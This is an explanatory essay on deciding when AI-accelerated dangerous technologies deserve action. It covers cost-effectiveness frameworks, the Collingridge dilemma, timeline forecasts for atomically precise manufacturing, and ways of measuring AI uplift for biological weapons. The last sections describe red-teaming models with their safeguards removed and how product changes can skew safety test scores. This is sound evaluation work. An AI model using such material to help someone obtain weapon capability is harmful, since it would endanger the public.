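# Deciding when a dangerous physical technology that AI could bring closer deserves action

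## What has to be decided, and the terms used

Engineered pathogens, swarms of armed drones and nuclear weapons are physical technologies that can kill very large numbers of people. Some technologies of this kind already exist, while others are still proposals, such as atomically precise manufacturing (a way to build large objects with every atom placed by design) and mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life). Advances in AI could make the proposed ones arrive sooner and the existing ones cheaper, more plentiful or easier to obtain. Governments, research funders and scientists therefore have to decide which of these technologies deserve work now, what kind of work, and which can wait. This is difficult in large part because the answer depends on when these developments will happen, which nobody knows.

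A physical technology is AI-enabled if AI speeds up its development, production or use, or opens any of these to more people. The word "physical" excludes malware and propaganda, although AI matters to both. The definition includes old inventions if AI changes how many of them the world can make or who can make them.

### Discovery, production and access

AI can speed up discovery. A harmless example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research non-profit Forethought, researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, which in some ways equals millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. Forethought describes a technology explosion, in which AI research labour compresses many decades of technical progress into a few years, and thinks a century of progress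 within a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human research effort. It also expects mathematics and computational biology to move faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. This difference matters a good deal for weapons, because a design harms nobody until someone has built it and made it work.

AI can also multiply production. Nuclear warheads can be built without new discoveries, but Forethought points out that an industrial base many times larger than today's, built and run by robots, could support arsenals larger by a similar factor. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* says the physical output of a fully automated economy would double about every year, compared with every few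 decades now. These rates should not be combined into one trend, because Epoch AI assumes that human engineers and factory workers run the expansion, while the yearly doubling starts only after machines have replaced them.

Finally, AI can widen access. Someone without laboratory training might use a chatbot to get through steps that used to require an expert. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped produce, reports that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Uplift is how much more the same people can do with AI than without it. How much it matters in practice depends on what other obstacles remain, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to judge how far material barriers hold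 novices back.

The meaning of "near" depends on the route. For atomically precise manufacturing, we need to forecast the date of its invention. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so for them we need to forecast factory output. For engineered pathogens, we need to forecast the number of people able to make one, which can grow for years without any single event that counts as an arrival.

### What "act now" can mean

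People who disagree about whether to act on a distant technology often have different actions in mind. The possible responses run, roughly, from cheap to costly:

1. Monitoring. Someone checks at intervals for signs that the technology is getting closer. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the careers-advice non-profit gives the example of companies forming around the subject. Acting now means deciding which signs count and whose job it is to look.
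2. Training a few experts. Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. 80,000 Hours thinks there should be at least two or three. Acting now means paying a handful of salaries, so that a government that suddenly needs advice has somebody to call.
3. Foundational research. This covers whether the technology is possible, which routes lead to it and which of those routes are safer. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists a consensus on feasibility among the goals a funder might pursue. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, doubted how much policy research could achieve without such a consensus.
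4. Building defences. Against engineered pathogens, Forethought suggests far-UVC lamps (ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes) in indoor spaces, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and systems to identify and track new pathogens. Acting now means buying and installing hardware.
5. Restricting the technology. A government, a treaty or a profession limits who may do the research, obtain the materials or use the product. Acting now means giving up some benefits and getting rivals to give them up too.

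The list ranks responses by cost, but they don't have to be taken in that order. A country can stockpile masks without first funding a decade of theory, particularly as masks also work against natural outbreaks. But the more a response costs, the more evidence it should need. Snodin's guess of a 4–5% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, which he calls unstable, could easily justify a few salaries, but it would be a weak basis for a global ban on a branch of chemistry.

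Monitoring costs little, but it works only if warning signs appear early enough to act on. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that atomically precise manufacturing will give warning signs, so people may be able to reduce the risk later without any work today. The lead time of a defence or rule is the time from starting work on it to having it in force. If a defence has a lead time of eight years, a sign that appears two years before the danger is little use.

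### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Funders who compare problems commonly ask how much is at stake (scale), how little work the problem receives (neglectedness) and how much of it extra work would solve (tractability). Coefficient Giving created the first version of this framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contains a quantitative one, which uses the word "solvability" for tractability. It defines the three factors so that their product is the quantity a funder actually wants, the good that one more person or dollar does:

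$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in work}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in work}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

The intermediate units cancel when the factors are multiplied. The assessor estimates tractability by asking what fraction of the problem would be solved if the work on it doubled. Neglectedness matters because one more person adds a lot to a tiny field but very little to a crowded one, where others have already taken the best opportunities.

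Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that technology A has a 1% chance of killing 100 million people and technology B has a 10% chance of killing as many. The expected deaths are one million for A and ten million for B.

| Invented figures | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if nobody does more | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| People already at work | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of the problem that doubling the work would solve | 2% | 2% |
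| Increase in work from one more person | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the problem that person solves | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Expected deaths that person averts | 2,000 | 200 |

A newcomer does ten times more good on A, even though B is a problem ten times larger. This calculation assumes that a tenth of a doubling achieves a tenth of what the full doubling would. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are more likely to be logarithmic, meaning that each successive doubling achieves about the same amount. The figures would then be roughly 2,750 for A and 290 for B, so a newcomer would still do more good on A.

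The tenfold gap between A and B deserves little trust by the framework's own standard. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores. It treats a difference of three points or less as a close call, and A leads B by two. The definition of the problem can also shift the result, because carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. "Insect-sized drones" may look more pressing than "autonomous weapons" only because the problem is defined more narrowly. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, and for a technology that does not exist, the assessor has no past programmes to learn from and must rely on judgement.

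For the present question the formula has a more specific gap, which is that it contains no term for time. Nothing in the table changes if A is due in 2030 or in 2070. Yet the date can change the answer completely:

- If 990 more people will join the field before A arrives, and their work would do just as well as work done today, the newcomer is in effect one addition to 1,000 people. The value drops from 2,000 expected deaths averted to 20.
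- If the newcomer is building a defence with a lead time of eight years and A arrives in five, the defence prevents none of the deaths in the three years between.
- If A arrives by an unexpected route, today's work may not apply to it. 80,000 Hours raises this about atomically precise manufacturing, where it is unsure that present work would stay relevant if automated research produced the technology.

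80,000 Hours concedes that it has no general way to account for problems that will receive much more effort in future, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today. An assessor can adjust the three factors by hand, counting people who will join the work later under neglectedness and wasted early work under tractability, but each adjustment needs a guess about dates that the formula does not supply. Explicit models of timing are meant to make those guesses visible.

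### Too early and too late

Someone who acts too early may spend years on a technology that never comes, or that comes in a form the work does not fit. Early work can also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that work on atomically precise manufacturing could raise interest in the technology and so hasten it, and that ill-considered first efforts could put other people off the subject. Restricting a technology early also means losing whatever good it would have done, which for atomically precise manufacturing might include better solar cells and new medical devices.

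Acting too late means the weapon exists before the defence or the rule. Some of that loss is permanent, because a society can't undo a pandemic the way it can repeal a bad regulation. This favours erring on the early side, but only with responses that are reversible and lose little if they prove unnecessary. Monitoring a technology needlessly for a few years costs part of a salary, whereas a needless ban could prevent decades of medical research, and nobody would see the cures that were lost.

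Waiting for good evidence and then acting promptly tends to fail as a way to avoid both errors. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote his statement of the problem in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, society can steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma.

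In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. A technology becomes hard to control largely through what Collingridge called entrenchment, as other technologies come to depend on it. Liebert and Schmidt note that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, so the dilemma cannot be used to decide which year to act in. They also doubt that its assumptions still hold, because much modern research pursues stated purposes from the start, which lets an assessor examine intentions and potential before there are any consequences to measure.

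That doubt is reasonable for the technologies discussed here. People already know that an engineered pathogen would be harmful, but not whether one is feasible, when, or for whom. Entrenchment also varies. Laboratories all over the world already rely on synthetic DNA, so rules for it have to accommodate legitimate users, whereas mirror bacteria do not exist and no industry depends on them. The dilemma is therefore most severe for technologies with large civilian uses and less so for those notable mainly for the harm they could do.

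*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than Collingridge's version suggests. Collingridge stressed the order of events, whereas Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, whose formulation the article compares with his, represented uncertainty explicitly. This difference matters in practice because waiting is useful only if it reduces the uncertainty, and time alone does not guarantee that.

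Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge, rather than giving up on control, wanted people to make decisions they could correct later. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. Genus and Stirling add that knowledge about a class of similar technologies may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when details of the one in question are missing. A system that tracks any new pathogen fits this advice well because its builders do not need to guess which pathogen will appear. But the advice is poorly suited to cases where a single error is irreversible. Once a self-spreading organism has escaped, no later decision can correct the error, so people have to keep their options open before release.

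The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's, except that waiting is risky because of speed rather than entrenchment. AI systems rapidly become more capable, while evidence on their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful interventions, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Entrenchment is therefore a risk of acting early here, rather than of acting late as in Collingridge's dilemma, because a hasty rule can become as hard to remove as a mature technology.

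The safeguards that developers added in 2025 are one response to this dilemma. The companies had no proof that their models would help a novice build a weapon, but they acted because they could not rule it out. That standard is reasonable for a chatbot filter, which the company can quickly loosen if the worry proves unfounded. It would forbid far too much if it were used to ban whole fields of research, because nobody can rule out harm from a technology that does not yet exist.

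## Estimating when a dangerous technology could arrive

A forecaster estimating when an unbuilt technology could arrive has to judge whether it is possible and how long the remaining work would take. AI makes the second judgement harder because it could change the pace of that work. Atomically precise manufacturing is a useful case study because its supporters have described it in detail for decades, critics have had time to object, and a few people have published probabilities with their reasoning.

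### Is it possible at all?

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea of atomically precise manufacturing in the 1980s. In the mature version he describes, a desktop-sized "nanofactory" would use arrays of molecular machines to guide reactive molecules into place, building objects from data files much as a 3D printer does. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive in 2004, although its criticisms seemed to concern an older and looser idea of machines that could assemble almost anything. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences gave the question four pages. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not think anyone could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such a system would reach. Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who knew the subject, including Drexler, for an investigation published in 2015, and found no scientific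 consensus on feasibility.

The five interviewees generally found some form of the technology plausible but disagreed about how much. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, thought it could work only for a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, then a physicist at Sheffield, doubted that anyone could get from the soft biological machines Drexler would start with to the hard, dry ones Drexler wants, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

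It helps to ask about feasibility in stages, as Snodin (2022) does in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* ("EA" is effective altruism). The most basic version, molecular machines that assemble small molecules into precise products, certainly works, because the ribosomes in living cells make proteins this way. He gives a 50% chance that a "complex" version is feasible, with stiff machines working very fast in a vacuum and feeding larger assembly systems. The version that would change the world must also make products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, using machinery that produces its own weight every three days. He thinks this is 10–50% likely if the complex version is feasible, or 5–25% likely overall.

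Snodin then considers "advanced nanotechnology", meaning any technology that matches those capabilities, however it works, and his estimate rises to 20–70%. The broader definition roughly triples the probability, so two forecasts of "nanotechnology" may differ only because the forecasters define it differently.

In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) take ribosomes and microscopes that can move single atoms as signs that the advanced technology is feasible. These are good evidence for the basic version, but much weaker evidence that vast numbers of such machines could work together cheaply and reliably. Snodin also counts it somewhat in Drexler's favour that nobody has shown the technology to be impossible. A commenter on his post objected that scientists who conclude it is impossible have little reason to publish, since a rebuttal would not help their own research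 or careers. This objection seems right, and it applies to most speculative technologies, since a lack of published refutations is informative only if somebody had a reason to write them.

### Four ways to estimate the date

One method is to list the capabilities the finished technology needs that nobody has yet demonstrated, guess how long each would take, and add up the times along the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Snodin saw little improvement in moving atoms with microscopes since IBM researchers first did it in 1989. On the biological route, nobody had yet used large protein structures to hold molecules in position while they bonded, which may be the first step. He guessed that the field had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years.

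At that pace, the remaining 90% would take 315 years. Yet his median date, assuming the technology is feasible, is 2110, 88 years after he wrote. He must therefore expect progress to become several times faster, and his date depends more on that expectation than on the milestones.

A list of milestones also includes only the gaps people have thought of, on the route they have in mind. Snodin guesses there is a roughly 80% chance that advanced nanotechnology, if it existed in 2040, would not look like Drexler's design. Even a single route may not have a list of milestones. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that hoped to build with diamond-like materials, the first known attempt to describe a full experimental pathway to a working nanofactory appeared only in 2025.

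Asking experts gets around this, because they can use knowledge they could not write down as a list. The forecaster should define the technology, ask for a probability by a given year, and record any conditions, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the date. In interviews in 2014 and early 2015, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that a version of the technology that could pose substantial risks might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three interviewees thought it was further off. The decade has passed, but that does not refute Drexler and Phoenix, because Snodin still knew of little research aimed at the technology in 2022, which suggests their conditions had not been met.

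A larger problem is that in a tiny field, the people who know most about a technology are often the ones who believe in it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its investigation drew heavily on Drexler's perspective, and disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who prepared it, had once worked with him. When outsiders do give estimates, they differ enormously. The commenter who explained the missing rebuttals put the chance of the technology arriving by 2040 below 1 in 10,000, and thought even a huge dedicated project would be unlikely to succeed. Another, who had been involved in a related startup, thought an organisation as competent as the Apollo programme could probably develop it in under ten years with about a billion dollars.

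Snodin replied to the sceptic that 99.99% confidence is very hard to justify, because in the most extreme scenarios some assumption that looked solid usually turns out to be false. The sceptic answered that applying this caution consistently would mean assigning roughly the same probability to ever more specific scenarios. Both have a point. When experts put the probability of something so poorly understood at 1% or less, the figure partly reflects how reluctant they are to be very confident about anything.

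Money and people are easier to count. A forecaster can estimate how many years a project would take by dividing its estimated total cost by what the field spends each year. Snodin guessed that $10–100 million a year was spent on work fairly well directed towards advanced nanotechnology. If a billion dollars were enough, the project would take between 10 and 100 years at that rate, which narrows the arrival date very little.

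The count can be too high or too low, because research labels are misleading. The 2015 US federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for "nanotechnology", but Open Philanthropy found no focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing. Meanwhile, much of the relevant progress was coming from protein engineers, and Snodin had the impression that most researchers in such fields had never heard of atomically precise manufacturing. Budgets can also change quickly. Jones told Open Philanthropy that roughly $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field, and a single wealthy donor could supply that.

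Finally, a forecaster can look at how long past technologies took from a similar stage. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945. Protein design was much slower. Drexler argued in 1981 that the ability to design proteins would open a path to atomically precise devices, but good protein design tools took some four decades to appear, as he recalls in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024). Atomically precise manufacturing could resemble either case, depending on whether a government decides it needs the technology urgently. A list of past successes leaves out the inventions that never arrived, so it makes the wait look shorter than it is.

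### What the 4–5% contains

None of these methods produced Snodin's probabilities mechanically. He made rough judgements, informed by considerations like those above, and split the possibilities according to whether transformative AI arrives first. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He gave 1–2% to the possibility that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. For the other path he multiplied three guesses:

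$$\underbrace{16\%}_{\text{transformative AI by 2040}} \times \underbrace{50\%}_{\text{nanotechnology is feasible}} \times \underbrace{40\%}_{\text{it follows by 2040}} \approx 3\%$$

Adding the two paths gives 4–5%, the figure that 80,000 Hours attributes to Snodin without mentioning that it includes arrival after transformative AI. Roughly two-thirds of the probability lies on that path. Snodin thinks work on nanotechnology strategy is probably much less useful if transformative AI comes first, because it is hard to plan for a world that has changed so much. A funder who agrees should use the 1–2% for arrival before transformative AI, which makes the case for present work about a third as strong.

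A forecaster can check whether such numbers are consistent with each other. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the technology is feasible and its hazard rate is constant, a median arrival date of 2110 implies a hazard rate of about 0.8% a year, or about a 13% chance of arrival by 2040. Multiplying that by the 50% chance that the technology is feasible gives 6% to 7%. Snodin's total is a little lower, which makes sense because so many steps are still missing that the yearly chance should be smaller at first than later. His numbers are at least consistent with one another, although he calls them "very made up and not stable".

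The smaller path also depends largely on AI. In his exchange with the sceptic, Snodin explained that the main scenario behind his 1–2% is that very powerful AI, still short of transformative, greatly speeds up the relevant research. Anyone who thinks AI will do little for chemistry until it is transformative would therefore put that probability considerably lower.

### Replacing the AI forecast

Snodin invites readers to substitute their own probabilities, and his 16% for transformative AI by 2040 is the obvious one to revisit. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence. They define this mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They disclose that language models drafted most of the text, while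 human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Central estimates from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from computing power, now fall in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years.

The last large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite gives a later date. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the survey dates from 2023, and its median was already 13 years earlier than the previous year's. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that changing only how a question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The field also has too few resolved forecasts to show whose methods work.

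None of these forecasts is exactly about transformative AI, let alone AI that can run a chemistry laboratory. An AI that could do most office work might still have to wait for experiments to finish. But anyone who accepts the estimates centred on the 2030s should put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 well above 16%. The table shows how a higher chance changes the estimate for the second path, keeping Snodin's 50% for feasibility.

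| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | 20% chance that nanotechnology follows by 2040 | 40% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% | 16% | 24% |

The percentages in the column headings assume that the technology is feasible. A forecaster who raises the chance of transformative AI should usually move right in the table as well as down, because AI that arrives in 2030 leaves ten years for nanotechnology to follow by 2040, compared with two years if AI arrives in 2038. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and thinks it would probably come early in that period, could reasonably end up near 15%, three times the original total.

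Feasibility then becomes the most important guess. With the middle figures in the table, raising the probability of feasibility from 20% to 70%, the two ends of Snodin's range, raises the total from 4% to 14%. AI might show sooner whether the machine is feasible, but it cannot make an impossible machine possible, so the total cannot exceed that probability.

### How much sooner?

The 40% for "it follows by 2040" conceals a judgement about how fast research would go with AI's help. A simple formula brings it into the open. Let T be the years the remaining work would take at today's pace, s the share of that time spent on work that AI can speed up, and k how many times faster that work becomes. The part that AI speeds up shrinks from sT years to sT/k, and the rest still takes (1−s)T. Adding the two gives

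$$\text{new time} = T \times \left[(1-s) + \frac{s}{k}\right]$$

If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster, a technology that is 30 years away at today's pace would arrive in 30 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 8.4 years. If AI sped up only half of the work by that much, the wait would be 30 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 16.5 years.

| Share of work AI can speed up | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
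| 50% | 22.5 years | 16.5 | 15.2 | 15 |
| 80% | 18 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 95% | 15.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Once AI makes work about ten times faster, the share of the work it speeds up matters more than any further gain in speed. If that share is 80%, going from ten times faster to infinitely fast saves 2.4 years, whereas raising the share to 95% at the same tenfold speed saves four. Forecasters should therefore spend less effort on predicting how clever AI will become and more on identifying which parts of the work would still go at the old pace.

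The formula assumes that AI starts helping today. If AI that can automate research is ten years away, the speed-up applies only to the remaining 20 years of work. The 80% case then takes 10 + 20 × 0.28 = 15.6 years rather than 8.4, and the 50% case takes 21 years. An error in the estimated arrival date of this AI therefore causes a smaller error in the estimated date of any technology that depends on it.

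T is also a guess. If T is 315 years, as in the milestone estimate, rather than 30, the 80% case gives 88 years, so a slow technology can remain distant even after a very large speed-up.

The formula also assumes that the shares stay fixed. But AI might replace some experiments with simulation, which would raise s, or robots might run more experiments in parallel, which would shorten the part that the formula leaves unchanged. The part that looked easy could also turn out to be harder than expected. A forecaster can account for these changes by dividing the work into stages and estimating s and k for each.

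### The technology explosion and its physical limits

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion, expect AI to speed up technical progress enough to fit a century of it into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. This hardly affects the combined total while AI contributes little, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the total starts to grow at AI's pace.

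They estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, that better algorithms add another factor of three a year, and that improvements made after the initial training add perhaps another factor of three. Multiplying these gives their growth figure of over 30 times a year. Each component is uncertain. For computing power alone, the 90% confidence interval they cite for 2022–2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

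Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up overall. By the formula, at most a tenth of the work could then stay at the old pace, even if AI made the rest instant. Forethought accepts that fields which depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, will lag behind.

Atomically precise manufacturing needs both simulation and experiment, and people who know the field disagree about how much of each. Drexler writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, a revised version of his 2024 post, that existing molecular simulation software can easily model the machinery. If so, AI could test most designs without a laboratory, and s would be high. The sceptic who commented on Snodin's post thinks that simulations accurate enough for the job take too much computing power to run at scale. The commenter says that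 even the more rigorous methods are off by a few percent on easy properties and struggle to follow a system for longer than trillionths of a second. If that is right, most designs need a physical test, and s may be nearer to a half.

A machine also has to be built before it can be physically tested. In 2025 Drexler released free software for designing nanoscale machines, and Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) describes one of the parts, a gear that exists only in simulation because current chemistry cannot make it. More AI labour would produce more designs, but someone would still have to find the reactions that make such a gear, then use the first crude machines to build better ones. Extra laboratories help when many candidates can be tried at once, but they help much less when each generation of machines must exist before work on the next can begin.

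Materials, factories and capital set further limits, but the argument for an industrial explosion is that these limits would loosen too. Forethought expects that very fast technical progress would probably lead to explosive industrial growth, with robots building factories and more robots. On the figures given earlier, this growth looks slower than the research explosion. If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months from 16,000 in 2025, it would take three years to reach a million a year, provided buyers could put the robots to use. A fully automated economy that doubled every year would take ten years to grow a thousandfold. Before full automation, the expansion also depends on investors willing to pay for plants years before the plants earn anything.

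How much these limits delay a danger depends on the technology. Factories largely determine when a nuclear arsenal could be ready. Physical limits might delay the first working nanofactory for decades, but production could then grow quickly. By Snodin's definition, a nanofactory makes its own weight in product every three days. If it could also copy itself, one kilogram of nanofactory would become a tonne in ten doublings, or about a month. Drexler's 1992 design study *Nanosystems* proposes faster systems, which double in under three hours, according to Open Philanthropy.

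### Has AI already moved the date?

In a March 2024 post, Drexler makes the boldest claim that AI has brought advanced nanotechnology closer. Protein design was supposed to be the first stage of his route there, but it remained an obstacle for forty years. He writes that the obstacle "has melted away" with AlphaFold and newer AI models that generate protein designs, and that the path is open again.

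Drexler's claim about proteins is well supported, and his 1981 proposal did identify the right obstacle. But the effect on the arrival date is smaller than the title of his post suggests. He says the chain of further developments "remains long", running from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. Snodin also knew about AlphaFold when he chose 1–2%, and cited it as a reason for shorter timelines, so anyone who starts from his estimate should adjust it only for later developments. Drexler also told readers in the post that they could ignore these prospects for most practical purposes, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research lead to the same conclusions.

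Sceptics have mostly written about a different route, building directly with diamond-like materials. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* discusses past attempts and warns that physics at the nanoscale presents obstacles that manufacturers have never met and may never overcome. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* says that this research petered out because the surfaces were hard to work with, but that protein folding proved far easier than anyone expected. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that Moriarty told an interviewer he did not believe the technique could scale up to making large objects from arbitrary materials.

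Before Drexler made his claim, Jones had already raised the doubt that bears most directly on it, which is whether soft machines could ever lead to hard ones. Better protein design improves only the soft machines, so a forecaster could watch for the transition to hard ones. Using protein machinery to build a stiff, non-biological component with atomic precision would be much stronger evidence of a shorter timeline than another advance in protein design.

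### How much warning to expect

Snodin thinks development would probably take many years and be obvious to outsiders, with well-known companies and many academic groups involved, much as in AI. Observers might detect even a secret government project if the relevant scientists stopped publishing. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed also thought sudden progress was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching closely, unless it came from a secret government project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was.

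The expectation of a long, visible build-up is less reassuring about early arrival, which is the case that matters for decisions today. Snodin observes that if advanced nanotechnology arrives within twenty years, it will probably be because progress was surprisingly fast, whether through an unexpectedly easy technical route or through AI. A long, visible build-up is typical of late arrival.

By speeding up development, AI would also shorten the warning time. Suppose a recognisable sign would normally appear 15 years before the technology is finished. If AI makes 80% of the remaining work ten times faster, the sign appears only 4.2 years before, which is too late for a defence that takes eight years to prepare. If the sign is the first working nanofactory, it might appear only weeks before mass production. The useful signs are therefore early ones, such as a first demonstration of assembly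 by protein machinery, and somebody has to be looking for them.

Snodin recommended spending relatively little for now, on foundational research and careful monitoring. He wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on advanced nanotechnology within three years, and perhaps the equivalent of four full-time researchers within five. Among other projects, he suggested planning what to do if the technology were certain to arrive in 2032, and keeping that plan in reserve. He ranked the subject slightly below biological risk, AI safety and AI governance for a researcher equally suited to all four. Whether more capable AI could do this preparation later is a separate question from when the technology could arrive.

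He also advised against speeding the technology up, since its effects could be very good or very bad and faster progress may be hard to reverse. A forecast that describes the missing milestones in detail can also help people reach them sooner. He therefore proposed sharing some findings only within a trusted circle, though outsiders can't correct forecasts they never see.

Umbrello and Baum are more hopeful about nanotechnology. They weighed its likely effects on wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel, without putting numbers on any of them, and tentatively found it beneficial overall. Their main reason is that it might make solar power and carbon dioxide removal cheap enough to deal with climate change. They stress that it could prove harmful overall if violence by rogue groups or risks from AI are larger than they assumed, and they don't think the technology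 is near yet. They add that if nanotechnology came before advanced AI, it might supply much faster computers and so leave people less time to make the AI safe, whereas if AI came first, it might help people manage nanotechnology.

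## Measuring what AI adds now: the case of biological weapons

Forecasts of atomically precise manufacturing have to rely on judgement because the machines do not exist. Pathogens and capable AI models already exist, so researchers can run experiments on how much AI helps people work with biology. The results are evidence about how many people could make a dangerous pathogen.

### Who gets the help, with what, and compared with what

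Uplift is the difference AI makes, so any claim about it needs a comparison. The statement that AI helps people make biological weapons is too vague to test until the tester specifies who gets the help, what they try to do, and what they would otherwise have used.

How much AI adds depends heavily on who is using it. Seven specialists tried out an AI agent for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the product. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and can judge the answers, and would help an undergraduate less. The effect also depends on the task, because answering questions, writing a plan and doing laboratory work require different abilities.

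The usual baseline is the internet without AI. This is becoming artificial, since search engines now put AI answers above their results and experimenters have to block those answers. A company deciding whether to release a model may also need to compare it with what people can already do using other available models. If an equally capable model is free to download, one more release adds little danger, even if AI in general adds a lot.

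Testers usually report uplift as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The ratio alone does not tell a government how worried to be. If N people attempt something, each with a chance p of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by u, then

$$\text{extra successes} = N \times p \times (u - 1)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups try to make a pathogen over a decade and each has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI. An AI uplift that multiplies that chance by 1.4 adds 0.08 expected successes, and one that multiplies it by 2.6 adds 0.32. If the chance without AI is only 0.01%, both increases are a hundred times smaller. AI might also raise the number of groups that try, by making the project look feasible to more people. Trials can't measure this effect because the experimenters recruit the participants and set them the task.

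### Tests on paper and tests with people

The cheapest method is to give the model an exam. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, every model OpenAI tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about know-how that scientists rarely write down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. On a third test, about fixing errors in published procedures, every model did worse than the median expert. Whether these models appear to be above or below expert level therefore depends on the choice of test.

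A low score is somewhat reassuring, although OpenAI warns that better prompting or further training could bring out abilities its tests missed. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a person would still have to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two of those steps. Novices solved biology problems on a computer, either with AI or with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also been scored on four of the eight sets of problems, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting full use out of them. The study did not test whether AI helps novices with hands-on work.

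Another method is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model whose safeguards the developer has removed. OpenAI's seven specialists spent three to five hours each with the agent and rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 out of 10. They said it could turn days of research into minutes, but that its mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. Experts can ask follow-up questions about a worrying answer, which an exam doesn't allow. But red-teaming has no control group, and the experts must guess how a novice, who might miss the errors they notice, would fare with the same advice.

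Changes to a product can also make such tests misleading. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was testing the agent for OpenAI when the product apparently changed and began answering after a single short burst of reasoning. Its scores on two of the tests fell below those of an older model. A tester who saw only those scores might have concluded that the new product was safer than the older model.

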